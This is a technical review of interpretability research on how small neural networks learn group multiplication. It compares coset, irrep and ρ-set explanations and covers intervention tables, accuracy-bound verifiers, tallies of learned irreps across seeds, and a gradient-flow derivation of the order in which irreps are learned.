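The first direct evidence for cosets came from a histogram of the left input's contribution to one neuron. Stander and colleagues found that the 120 values fell into a few narrow groups, which were the cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. The pattern formed late in training. At step 100,000, the neuron already gave strongly negative values on one coset but varied widely within the others. By step 130,000, almost all the variation within cosets had disappeared.

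To check the other neurons, they compared each neuron's variance within the cosets of every subgroup with its overall variance. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to try them all. More than 99.2% of neurons passed their threshold for at least one subgroup. For the vast majority of those, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

Removing the neurons that failed the threshold left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it only to 99% and 98% in the other two. With a much stricter threshold, one ten-millionth of the total variance, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still got every pair right, although accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

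The output weights also depend on which coset a neuron detects. Their average correlation was 0.814 between neurons that detect the same coset. It was −0.002 between neurons whose subgroups are conjugate but different, such as H₁ and H₂, even though these neurons often use the same irrep. Two neurons that share an irrep therefore don't necessarily contribute to the same answers.

The choice of subgroups varied between seeds. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons based on H₁ to H₅, the subgroups that fix one object. Networks that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup generally relied on this kind. Many others used a mixture, often including many subgroups with only one or two neurons each. Since functions constant on the cosets of H₁ to H₅ can contain only the trivial and standard irreps, all 128 S5 networks must have learned the standard irrep to some extent.

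Stander and colleagues also found that neurons based on one subgroup of S5, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, used one of S5's two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in different runs. Functions constant on this subgroup's cosets can contain both of these irreps, as well as the sign irrep. GCR would count the two versions as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues say they behave identically and conclude that the irrep has no real connection with what the circuit does.

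The same case is also a problem for Stander and colleagues' own account, because cosets alone do not explain why a neuron settles on one irrep when its subgroup allows several. They concede that they cannot explain this, but suspect that it has to do with maximising the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones.

### Interventions on a group without cosets

Stander and colleagues also altered trained networks to test whether the neurons work by cancellation, and the results matched all their predictions. They predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would ruin the network's performance, but that reversing both would do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because a single neuron could then detect a mismatch in either direction. Shifting the sums upward from zero would do more damage than shifting them downward, because it would activate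 neurons that should be inactive.

Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so a coset circuit is impossible. The table gives the average accuracy and loss over 128 runs for each group.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
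| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right look-up tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
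| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the improvement with the absolute value, which had seemed like especially strong evidence because Stander and colleagues thought GCR could not account for it. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and in Wu and colleagues' account of the circuit, the x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore just doubles the useful part of the logits. In a network that is already nearly perfect, doubling the logits roughly squares the loss, which would take 10⁻⁶ to around 10⁻¹². The interventions are consistent with a coset circuit, but they can't distinguish it from other circuits that work by cancellation.

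### Five vectors that S5 permutes

Wu and colleagues searched their 100 S5 networks for structure that would explain both the cosets and the irreps. They found that each irrep's neurons are built around a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices only rearrange. They call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

For the standard irrep, the smallest such set has five vectors. The permutation matrices rearrange five basis vectors, and subtracting the average of all five from each one gives the set. The first vector is v₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5), and each of the others has the 4/5 in a different position. The coordinates of each vector add up to zero, so all five lie in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep. There they are the corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. If g sends i to j, the matrix ρ(g) sends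 vᵢ to vⱼ.

The circuit also uses one fixed vector q from the same space. It has a neuron for each ordered pair of the five vectors, 25 in all. The neuron for vᵢ and vⱼ has the following weights, up to scale, where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results:

- from the left input, vᵢ · ρ(a)q
- from the right input, −q · ρ(b)vⱼ
- to candidate c, −vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ

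Let q = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and take the neuron for v₁ and v₅. Its left weight is the coordinate of q at the object that a sends to 1. Its right weight is minus the coordinate of q at the object that b sends 5 to. These weights are the numbers in the table for the coset neuron above, so the coset neuron is also a ρ-set neuron. Its output weight is −4/5 for candidates that send 5 to 1 and +1/5 for all others.

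Adding up the 25 neurons gives the whole computation. Let g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab, and write g(k) for the object that g sends k to. With this q, the score for c comes to

score(c) = 8 − Σₖ ReLU(q_g(k) − qₖ),

where the sum runs over the five objects. If c is the right answer, g moves nothing and the score is 8. If c is wrong, some of the differences q_g(k) − qₖ are not zero. All five add up to zero, because g only rearranges the coordinates of q, so at least one must be positive and the score falls below 8. In the running example, the right answer (1 2 3) scores 8, the candidate (1 2) scores 6, and the wrong-order product (1 3 2) scores 4. The second neuron with reversed signs turns out to be unnecessary, because the other 24 neurons make up for what ReLU removes.

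Under GCR, the score for c measures how well ρ(c) matches ρ(a)ρ(b). Under the ρ-set circuit, it measures how well ρ(c) matches ρ(a)Mρ(b), where M is a fixed matrix that depends on q and the five vectors. The two would agree if M were a multiple of the identity matrix, but it isn't for the q used here. Swapping objects 1 and 2 in g lowers the score by 2 points and swapping 1 and 5 lowers it by 8, but the standard character has the same value for every swap. As a result, the character explains only 53% of the variance of the scores in this example. This may be part of why characters explained as little as 39% of the variance in the S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained.

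Wu and colleagues show that a neuron's input weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they are constant on cosets and use a single irrep. Neither condition is enough alone. The standard character uses only the standard irrep, but it cannot be constant on cosets because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. A function that is constant on cosets can also mix several irreps. In Wu and colleagues' networks, the matrix that describes each neuron's weights within its irrep also has rank one, so two vectors determine it. He and colleagues later derived this pattern for their simplified network.

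*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) finds similar geometry in a related task, in which networks keep track of a state as they read a sequence of elements of A5. The average internal states for the five cosets of one subgroup form an approximate regular simplex in four dimensions, like v₁ to v₅. But the group action describes these averages much better than it describes individual steps, and the algebra does not explain why training produces this arrangement.

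### Turning explanations into accuracy bounds

Because the interventions could not separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They wrote programs that use an explanation to prove that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each program, called a verifier, works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower limit for the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer in the copy.
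3. Find an upper limit for how far the real network's logits can differ from the copy's.
4. Count the input pairs for which the gap is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must get all the counted pairs right. The bound is valid even if the explanation is false, because a poor explanation produces a copy that differs too much from the network, and the bound then drops towards zero. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy, so a verifier is only useful if it is faster. The ρ-set explanation saves time because the copy's scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The copy's gap is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, and checking one pair is enough to find it.

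The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound over all 100 was 50.4%, but few networks were near that figure, and about half had a bound of zero.

Wu and colleagues found faults in many of the networks that failed. In some, q differed from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at an inferior solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Forty-five networks had one of these two faults, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

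The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. Its verifier averaged each neuron's weights over the cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the explanation does not specify. That includes how large the output weights should be and which numbers the network uses, out of the many sets that cancel on the right cosets. The explanation also does not cover the bias in the output layer, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one for this test, but the bounds were still zero.

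They did not build a verifier for GCR, whose unspecified multiplication step leaves it unclear what the idealised neurons would be.

Although a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a bound of zero is only weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that some worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been harsher than necessary. The test shows that the ρ-set explanation is more complete, and right for about half of their S5 networks. By their own inspection, it failed for 48 of 100 networks trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and for 78 of 100 trained on A5.

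### Two groups with the same character table

In 2026 a researcher posted an experiment online that tried another way to distinguish between the coset and irrep accounts. It used two groups with 104 elements, the dicyclic group and the dihedral group, which consists of the symmetries of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The two groups have the same character table, with four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps, so no measurement based only on characters can tell them apart. But their subgroups differ greatly, with 53 two-element subgroups in the dihedral group and one in the dicyclic group. Their irreps also differ, since real matrices can express all 25 of the dihedral group's two-dimensional irreps but only 12 of the dicyclic group's.

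The researcher trained one-layer transformers on both groups and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the product's coset from a network's internal activity. As a control, the researcher predicted the same cosets from only the irreps that the network used. Some probes reached 100% accuracy, but over the 27 seeds where the networks generalised on both groups, the probes were on average less accurate than the control, by 5.5 percentage points for the dihedral group and 4.4 points for the dicyclic group.

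This result is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems. If a neuron's weights use a single irrep and are also constant on cosets, as Wu and colleagues found in S5, then the irreps already contain the coset information, and probing for cosets adds none. The probes also covered only the groups' seven normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide, whereas the circuit that Stander and colleagues describe relies mainly on conjugate pairs of non-normal subgroups. Each of the dihedral group's 52 reflections generates a non-normal subgroup, and the experiment tested none of these subgroups.

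The groups differed most clearly in training. Networks trained on the dihedral group grokked for 35 of 38 seeds, after about 20,000 epochs on average, and those trained on the dicyclic group for 29 of 38, after about 40,000. Six of the nine dicyclic failures never got beyond memorising the training pairs. When the researcher extended the experiment to 138 seeds, 129 grokked for the dihedral group and 112 for the dicyclic. Neither account predicts this difference, since both describe the finished network rather than how long it takes to form. The difference may also depend on network size. In a trial with transformers four times as wide, grokking took about as long for one group as for the other, though there were only four seeds for each.

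The researcher also compared how well full representation matrices and characters alone explained the logits. The difference between the groups was not significant with 27 seeds (p = 0.25). It became significant with 105 seeds (p = 0.0019), but in the opposite direction to the one the researcher had predicted. This test, by one person on one pair of groups, does not settle the dispute.

*Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* also supports the coset account, reporting that neurons in both transformers and simpler networks activate on cosets or approximate cosets of dihedral groups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate cosets to extend the account to modular addition, including groups with no suitable exact cosets. A version of the coset account would then cover groups like addition modulo 53,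 but with a looser definition of a coset.

### What it means for a network to learn an irrep

A network that "learned the standard irrep" does not have to store 4 × 4 matrices and multiply them. A ρ-set circuit takes only the four coordinates of the vector ρ(a)q from the left input, rather than all 16 entries of the matrix ρ(a). No neuron multiplies matrix entries, and the product ρ(a)Mρ(b) appears only when the output layer adds the neurons together. Some networks may store more. The look-up tables in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues used all 16 directions of the standard irrep, so that network probably did not rely on a single circuit with one q.

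The statement still has a clear meaning as a description of the weights and logits. Each neuron's weights are combinations of one irrep's matrix entries, and the logits correlate with that irrep's character. All three research groups observed both patterns, and Wu and colleagues found single-irrep neurons even in the networks that their explanation did not fit. A count of which irreps appear in which runs therefore doesn't depend on which explanation of the mechanism is right.

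The mechanism does matter for explaining those counts, because it affects how many neurons an irrep needs. If a network multiplied full matrices, that number would depend on their dimension. A ρ-set circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the number depends on the size of the set. The standard-sign irrep has the same dimension as the standard irrep, but its matrices for odd permutations also negate the five vectors, so its smallest set contains v₁ to v₅ and their negatives.

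| Irrep | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| five-dimensional, character −1 on swaps | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| standard-sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| five-dimensional, character +1 on swaps | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 6d | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign irrep needs only two to four neurons, fewer than any of these. A full circuit for 6d would need about three times the main network's 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest set, unlike dimension, puts the irreps in the same order as the frequencies Chughtai and colleagues found. They give 12 as the size for the second five-dimensional irrep in the table, but the subgroup they list for it has 12 elements and therefore 10 cosets, so the size should be 10. With that correction, set size alone cannot rank this irrep against standard-sign.

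## Which representations S5 networks learned across seeds, and in what order

The main record of which irreps S5 networks learn comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who trained 50 networks of the main type, each with 128 neurons, using the same settings but different seeds. They counted an irrep as learned if it was a key representation, meaning that its logit similarity was above 0.005.

The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b less often, and in roughly equal numbers. None of the 50 networks learned 6d, although it starts with the largest share of the weights. Networks most often had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

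Chughtai and colleagues published these counts as a chart and did not list the 50 runs individually, so the broad ranking is more reliable than any fine comparison. For example, they describe standard-sign and the two five-dimensional irreps as about equally common, while the set sizes that Wu and colleagues give imply that one five-dimensional irrep was more common than standard-sign and the other less common. In 50 runs, a difference of a few networks could easily be due to chance. The absence of 6d also does not prove that networks cannot learn it. If 6% of networks learned it, a sample of 50 would miss it about one time in 20.

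Two other research teams trained more networks on S5, but neither published a tally by irrep. Stander and colleagues sorted neurons by subgroup instead. All 128 of their networks used both the sign and standard irreps, which is consistent with the top of the ranking.

### Eight S5 runs in detail

For each of their seven groups, Chughtai and colleagues also list four networks of the main type and four one-layer transformers individually. These are the eight S5 runs:

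| Architecture | Seed | Key irreps, in the order learned | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main type | 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Main type | 2 | sign, standard | 2.94 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Main type | 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | 4.32 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Main type | 4 | sign, standard | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Transformer | 1 | sign, standard-sign | 1.42 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Transformer | 2 | sign, standard-sign | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
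| Transformer | 3 | sign, standard | 9.39 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Transformer | 4 | sign, standard | 9.51 × 10⁻⁸ |

Counting the runs in which each irrep appears gives a ranking much like the one from the 50 seeds:

| Irrep | Main type (of 4) | Transformers (of 4) | Total (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| standard | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| standard-sign | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5d-a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5d-b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
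| 6d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every network learned the sign irrep and at least one four-dimensional irrep. Two of the transformers learned standard-sign without learning standard, but none of the four main-type networks did.

The networks that learned more irreps did not perform better, though there were only a few runs. The main-type network with four irreps had more than ten times the test loss of the two networks with only two. Among the main-type networks trained on S6, the one with five irreps likewise had the highest loss, and the one with three had the lowest.

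### Main-type networks and transformers

The transformers have 512 neurons, four times as many as the main S5 network, and more parameters overall, but they learned fewer irreps in every group. This surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The table gives the average number of key representations over four seeds, next to the number of non-trivial irreps over the real numbers.

| Group | Irreps available | Main type | Transformers |
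|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | 12.25 | 3.5 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 59 | 11.75 | 4 |
| Symmetries of the 59-sided polygon (D59) | 30 | 10.5 | 3.75 |
| Symmetries of the 61-sided polygon (D61) | 31 | 12.25 | 5 |
| S5 | 6 | 2.75 | 2 |
| S6 | 10 | 4 | 1.75 |
| A5 | 4 | 3.25 | 2 |

The gap is widest in the first four groups. Part of it may come from the low threshold for counting an irrep. An irrep at the threshold of 0.005 explains only 1/40,000 of the logits' variance.

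The individual lists suggest that some entries are by-products of others. In the cyclic and dihedral groups, each two-dimensional irrep corresponds to a frequency. One main-type network trained on addition modulo 113 has the key frequencies 7, 22, 25, 24, 36, 30, 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50, in that order. The last five are the doubles of the first five. Doubling 7, 22, 24 and 25 gives 14, 44, 48 and 50, and doubling 36 gives 72, which corresponds to the same irrep as 113 − 72 = 41.

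In the lists for the 16 main-type networks trained on cyclic and dihedral groups, 74 of the 187 entries are double a frequency earlier in the same list, compared with about 23 expected by chance. ReLU is a likely cause, because its output includes half the absolute value of its input, and the absolute value of a wave repeats twice as often as the wave. A neuron that receives frequency k therefore also outputs some of frequency 2k, and a small amount of 2k in the logits is enough to pass the threshold.

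The transformers' lists contain only two such doubles among 65 entries, even though they also use ReLU. Without the doubles, the average for the main type in these four groups falls from about 12 irreps to 7, compared with 4 for the transformers. The transformers still learn fewer, but the difference is smaller than in the published counts.

This problem seems less likely to affect the S5 counts. In the main S5 network, sign and standard were far above the threshold and the other four irreps were at zero, so any sensible threshold would give the same answer. But Chughtai and colleagues do not report how a higher threshold would change the 50-seed tally, and the counts for the rarer irreps are most likely to be affected.

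They also don't base the threshold on what untrained networks score. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows why this can matter, using a different measure on two-layer transformers. The measure rises from 0 to 1 as more neurons share the same strongest irrep. For S5, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.08 for random noise but 0.40 for 200 untrained networks, so a threshold based on the noise would have let untrained networks pass as having learned structure. Logit similarity may not have this weakness, and the zeros in the main network are reassuring, but it would be easy to check against untrained networks.

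### The order in which irreps appear

In the main S5 network, the sign irrep appeared in the logits around epoch 250, while the network was still memorising its training pairs. The standard irrep appeared around epoch 50,000, in the middle of the long plateau after memorisation and more than 30,000 epochs before the test loss began to fall sharply. Each irrep emerged suddenly, at about the same time in the left table, the right table and the output weights.

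Chughtai and colleagues also averaged the logit similarities over the 50 seeds at each point in training. The averages show that networks consistently learn the sign irrep early. They are less informative about the other irreps, because an average does not show the order within any one network. A low curve for standard-sign could mean that most networks never learned it, that they learned it late, or a mix of the two.

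The eight individual lists show the order of learning, which follows dimension in every case: the sign first, then four-dimensional irreps, then any five-dimensional ones. However, six of the networks learned only the sign and one four-dimensional irrep, so they show only that the sign comes before an irrep that can solve the task. The other two learned faithful irreps of different dimensions, and in both, the five-dimensional irrep came last.

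A network can also learn an irrep after it has begun to generalise. In an S5 run that differed from the main one only in its seed, the network grokked twice. Its test loss first fell when weight decay removed the memorised answers and left a working circuit for the standard irrep. The loss then levelled off while the network learned 5d-b, around epoch 100,000, before falling again. If training had stopped at the first drop, 5d-b would probably not have counted as learned.

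### Exceptions in other groups

The order is less regular for the other groups. In two of the main-type networks trained on D61, the one-dimensional sign irrep, which assigns +1 to rotations and −1 to reflections, came seventh in one and eighth in the other, after several two-dimensional irreps. Most of these long lists end with frequencies in numerical order, such as 2, 20, 24, 28, 44, 56, which looks more like sorting by label than a real order of learning. But the frequencies listed before the sign irrep in these two networks are not in numerical order, so the networks probably did learn it late.

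The sign still tends to come early in dihedral groups. Of the 16 networks trained on D59 and D61, 11 learned it, and six of those learned it first. If the lists were in random order, we would expect it to come first in only one or two. A more recent experiment by Marchetti and colleagues on the symmetries of a triangle also found that the network learned the sign before the two-dimensional irrep. But five of the 16 dihedral networks never learned the sign, so it is optional. The two-dimensional irreps listed for these groups are all faithful, because 59 and 61 are prime, and one of them is enough to solve the task.

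Addition modulo 118 shows no such tendency. Its sign irrep assigns +1 to even numbers and −1 to odd ones. Five of the eight networks learned it, and one learned it before any other irrep, which is about what chance would give. Dimension may be a poor guide to simplicity here, since the other irreps are two-dimensional only because the matrices have to be real.

The clearest exceptions come from A5. This group consists of 60 even permutations, so it has no sign irrep. Its four non-trivial irreps have dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5 and are all faithful, so A5 can be used to test the effect of dimension without any influence from the sign.

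| Architecture | Seed | Key irreps of A5, in the order learned | Their dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main type | 1 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 4, 3, 3 |
| Main type | 2 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 4, 3, 3 |
| Main type | 3 | 3d-a, 5d-a, standard | 3, 5, 4 |
| Main type | 4 | 5d-a, 3d-a, standard, 3d-b | 5, 3, 4, 3 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3d-a, 3d-b | 3, 3 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3d-a, 3d-b | 3, 3 |
| Transformer | 3 | 5d-a, 3d-b, 3d-a | 5, 3, 3 |
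| Transformer | 4 | standard | 4 |

Five of these networks learned irreps of more than one dimension, and none learned them in order of dimension. The third transformer is weaker evidence because its test loss, 0.195, was far higher than that of the others, but none of the four main-type networks followed that order either.

Six of the eight networks trained on S6 learned the sign representation, and all six learned it first. The other two, a main-type network and a transformer, did not learn it. Every other irrep the networks learned was five-dimensional, the smallest dimension of any faithful irrep of S6, so none learned the irreps of dimension 9, 10 or 16. These runs therefore don't show the order in which networks learn faithful irreps of different sizes, but they are consistent with the S5 result that networks rarely or never learn the largest ones.

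### How far four seeds can mislead

S6 also offers a way to see how much these small samples vary by chance. Stander and colleagues mention that it is the only symmetric group with an outer automorphism, a rearrangement of the group's elements that preserves all products but does not come from relabelling the objects being permuted. It swaps the standard irrep with either 5d-a or 5d-b.

A network receives the 720 elements as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the task favours the standard irrep over its partner. Any difference in how often the two appear must come from the random starting weights or the random choice of training pairs. Across the eight S6 runs, the standard irrep appeared four times, 5d-a twice and 5d-b eight times, so one of the pair appeared twice as often as the other whether the partner is 5d-a or 5d-b. The split was even more uneven among the transformers, since all four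 learned 5d-b and none learned the standard irrep.

A difference of this size between two S5 irreps does not establish a preference. For example, two of the four S5 transformers learned standard-sign, but this is only weak evidence that transformers learn it more often than main-type networks do. The 50-seed tally gives a much better estimate of the frequencies, but it covers only one architecture and one group.

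### Two claims about simplicity

Chughtai and colleagues write that "It is not the case that networks learn simple representations over complex representations", and also that "Lower dimensional representations are generally (but not always) learned first." The first statement is about which irreps a finished network contains, and the second is about when each irrep appears during training, so a network that learns the sign at epoch 250 and 5d-b at epoch 100,000 is consistent with both.

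Networks trained on S5 often learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned standard more often than standard-sign, even though the researchers say that standard-sign performs better for the same total weight. The researchers had expected dimension to determine which irreps a network learned, because they measured an irrep's complexity by the number of independent directions that its matrix entries span, which is d² for an irrep of dimension d. Standard and standard-sign, both four-dimensional, are the smallest faithful irreps of S5, so the researchers had predicted that networks would learn nothing larger, and would either choose arbitrarily between these two or learn both.

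This excludes a strict rule based on dimension but is compatible with a tendency. Chughtai and colleagues describe a probabilistic trend between an irrep's dimension and how often networks learn it, and suggest that a better measure of complexity might exist. They add that it is unclear which irreps a network should find simplest, because a larger irrep may give better performance for the same weight.

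The claim that networks learn smaller irreps first depends heavily on the sign irrep. In S5, S6 and the two dihedral groups, the sign came first in 20 of the 25 individually listed networks that learned it. The researchers attribute this to the sign being very easy to learn but generalising poorly, while the faithful irreps are harder to learn and generalise better. The evidence that networks learn smaller faithful irreps before larger ones is thin, since two S5 networks fit the pattern and five A5 networks do not.

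### Changing the width of the network

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment many times with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, and noticed no effect of size on which irreps the networks learned. This is some evidence that the tally is not specific to networks with 128 neurons. But they give no counts for each width, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Small networks also often failed to generalise, and if success depended on finding particular irreps, the ones that did generalise would not be a representative sample.

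Networks of all sizes learned the sign representation early, including those that never generalised, so learning it does not indicate that a network will generalise. Some of the small networks that did generalise lost the sign representation later in training, apparently freeing capacity for a higher-dimensional irrep that helped more with generalisation.

A tally taken at the end of training would omit the sign representation in such a network, even though it was probably the first irrep the network learned. In the run that grokked twice, an early tally would have omitted 5d-b. The irreps counted as learned therefore depend partly on when the tally is taken. The 50-seed tally describes networks after long training under weight decay, which can remove irreps as well as favour them, so a correct explanation of which irreps appear first might not predict that tally.

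### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues collected this record to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. The hypothesis matters for mechanistic interpretability because researchers usually analyze one small network and hope that the findings apply to others. Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from image recognition, where researchers have found similar curve detectors in the early layers of different networks.

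The paper distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, networks share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For group composition, the features are irreps and the circuits are the ways the weights use them.

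The researchers conclude that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. They think all the networks run the same algorithm, GCR, but differ in which irreps they use, how many they use and the order in which they learn them. They report that the choice of irreps varies between seeds even when the training data and architecture are identical. Since every update uses all the training pairs, this variation must come from the starting weights.

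The case against strong universality is solid despite the problems with the threshold. Two of the S5 transformers learned only sign and standard, and two learned only sign and standard-sign. The sign representation cannot identify the right answer on its own, so each network must have relied on its one four-dimensional irrep, which differs between the two pairs. This argument holds whether the networks multiply matrices or compare cosets.

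The case for weak universality depends more on the mechanism. If the shared principle is GCR, the doubts about its multiplication step apply here too. The more cautious claim that each neuron uses a single irrep has better support, because Wu and colleagues found this pattern even where their own explanation failed.

No one can yet predict which irreps a particular seed will produce, but "arbitrary" is a strong word for the choice, because across 50 seeds the sign and standard irreps appeared most often and the 6d irrep never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues compare the possible features to a periodic table that researchers could fill in by studying many networks. Studying only their main S5 network would have revealed just two of the six non-trivial irreps. They therefore recommend checking any finding about a circuit on several networks, and point to an existing set of language models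 that differ only in their seeds.

They also suggest that the starting weights may contain "lottery tickets", parts of the network that already favour a particular solution. If so, a network's irreps might be predictable before training. The later theorem by He and colleagues is consistent with this, because it guarantees that each neuron learns some non-trivial irrep but does not single out one irrep for all neurons.

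## The proof that lower-dimensional representations are learned first

Marchetti and colleagues use the way a network's inputs encode a group's elements to derive the order in which the network should learn the group's irreps. With one-hot inputs, it should learn lower-dimensional irreps first. The derivation covers products of any number of elements, and the effect of dimension grows with that number. For products of two elements, as in the S5 experiments, dimension gives the sign irrep a clear advantage but makes little difference among the irreps that can solve the task.

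### Composing a sequence of elements

The network receives k group elements and must output their product, so the ordinary task is the case k = 2. Training uses every possible sequence, which is 1,728,000 examples for S5 with k = 3.

Marchetti and colleagues start from a list x with one number per group element, and they encode each element by rearranging this list according to the group's multiplication. The encoding is one-hot if x is 1 at the identity and 0 elsewhere, but x can take other values. They also subtract the average from x, which removes the trivial irrep. The network's target is the encoded product.

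The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron takes one number from each input, adds them and applies a polynomial of degree k, such as the square for k = 2. Training minimises the squared difference between output and target, without weight decay. The analysis covers the limit in which the random starting weights shrink to zero.

Squared error makes this task more demanding than the one Chughtai and colleagues set. Their networks only had to give the right answer the highest score, which a single faithful irrep can do. To reproduce the target exactly, a network has to learn every irrep in the encoding, including 6d, which none of their 50 networks learned. The theory therefore predicts the order in which a network learns irreps, but not which ones it leaves out.

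### Alternating gradient flow

The derivation uses a method that Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, developed for two-layer networks with very small starting weights. The loss of such networks tends to fall in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. The method approximates this by alternating between two phases:

1. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron separately adjusts the direction of its weights to increase its utility, which is the average match between its output and the error that remains. The loss hardly changes.
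2. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility grows quickly and becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of the neurons that are still dormant.

Kunin and colleagues tested the method on addition modulo 20, using an encoding made of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies from strongest to weakest, and its training closely followed the method's predictions.

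The method approximates gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the two match covers only diagonal linear networks, very simple models in which each input has its own coefficient, the product of two weights. There is no general proof yet, so Marchetti and colleagues prove their result about the order of learning only for the approximation.

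### The selection score

Marchetti and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron has the highest possible utility when all its weights lie in one irrep, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The best irrep is the one with the highest score among those the network has not yet learned:

score(ρ) = ‖x̂(ρ)‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (C·d)^((k−1)/2)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x̂(ρ) is the d × d matrix that the group Fourier transform of x assigns to the irrep ρ. Marchetti and colleagues sum over the group here instead of averaging.
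- ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix stretches any vector. It measures how strongly the encoding contains the irrep.
- k is the number of elements in the sequence.
- d is the dimension of the irrep.
- C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. The network's weights are real, so a neuron that uses a complex irrep has to use its conjugate as well, which doubles the effective dimension. All the irreps of S5 are real.

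Dimension matters because a single neuron captures less of a matrix product when the matrices are larger. For k = 2 with one-hot inputs, let r(g) be the top-left entry of ρ(g). The squares of the d² entries of ρ(g) add up to d, and each entry contributes equally when averaged over the group, so the average of r(g)² is 1/d. Suppose a neuron uses √d · r(g) for both its input and output weights, where the factor √d gives neurons for different irreps the same sum of squared weights.

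The neuron's utility is then proportional to the average of

√d·r(a) × √d·r(b) × √d·r(ab)

over all pairs. By the rule for matrix multiplication, r(ab) is a sum of d terms. The first is r(a)r(b), and the others contribute nothing on average because different matrix entries are orthogonal. What remains is d^(3/2) times the averages of r(a)² and r(b)², which gives d^(3/2)/d² = 1/√d.

For the sign irrep, the product of the three numbers is 1 for every pair, so the average is 1, compared with 1/2 for the standard irrep. Each additional input multiplies the utility by √d from its weights and by 1/d from the averaging, which divides it by √d overall. The utility therefore falls faster with dimension when the sequence is longer. The full proof shows that no neuron with the same total weight can have higher utility.

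### Scores for S5

With one-hot inputs, x̂(ρ) is the identity matrix for every non-trivial irrep, so every strength is 1 and the score depends only on dimension and sequence length.

| Irreps | Dimension | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| standard, standard-sign | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5d-a, 5d-b | 5 | 0.447 | 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.04 |
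| 6d | 6 | 0.408 | 0.167 | 0.068 | 0.028 |

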